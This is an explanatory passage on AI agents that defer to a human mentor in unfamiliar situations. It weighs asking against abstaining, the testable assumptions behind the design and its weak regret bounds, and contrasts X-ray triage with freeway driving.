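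An agent that can ask a mentor doesn't need a default action that is safe in every situation, because the mentor can tell it to keep going as well as to stop. Asking is therefore better than abstaining when the agent is driving a car or treating a patient, provided the answer arrives in time. If it doesn't, the agent still needs a safe default while it waits.

### Do the new assumptions fit better?

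In high-stakes systems, the assumption that mistakes are recoverable is false for a fatal crash, and engineering can't make it true. The assumptions that replace it may also be false, but developers can test them and improve the system where they fail. They can measure how quickly mentors answer, try the detector on unfamiliar inputs, and find out what happens when the system stops. Operators can also use the new assumptions to tell when the system shouldn't run, for example when no mentor is on duty.

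The guarantees are much less useful in practice than the design behind them. With ten dimensions, the mentor answers more than half the questions in a million-step run, and the regret bound is still too weak to guarantee anything. Developers can use the design today, in which an AI learns from someone competent, acts alone only near cases that person has already settled, and asks before trying anything new.

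The design suits some high-stakes work well. A system that reads X-rays can compare each image with thousands of earlier ones and pass the unfamiliar ones to a radiologist, who can usually take several minutes without harming the patient. The design is much less suited to a car in freeway traffic, because the mentor may have only a few seconds to respond to an unfamiliar scene, and stopping to wait for an answer could cause a crash.
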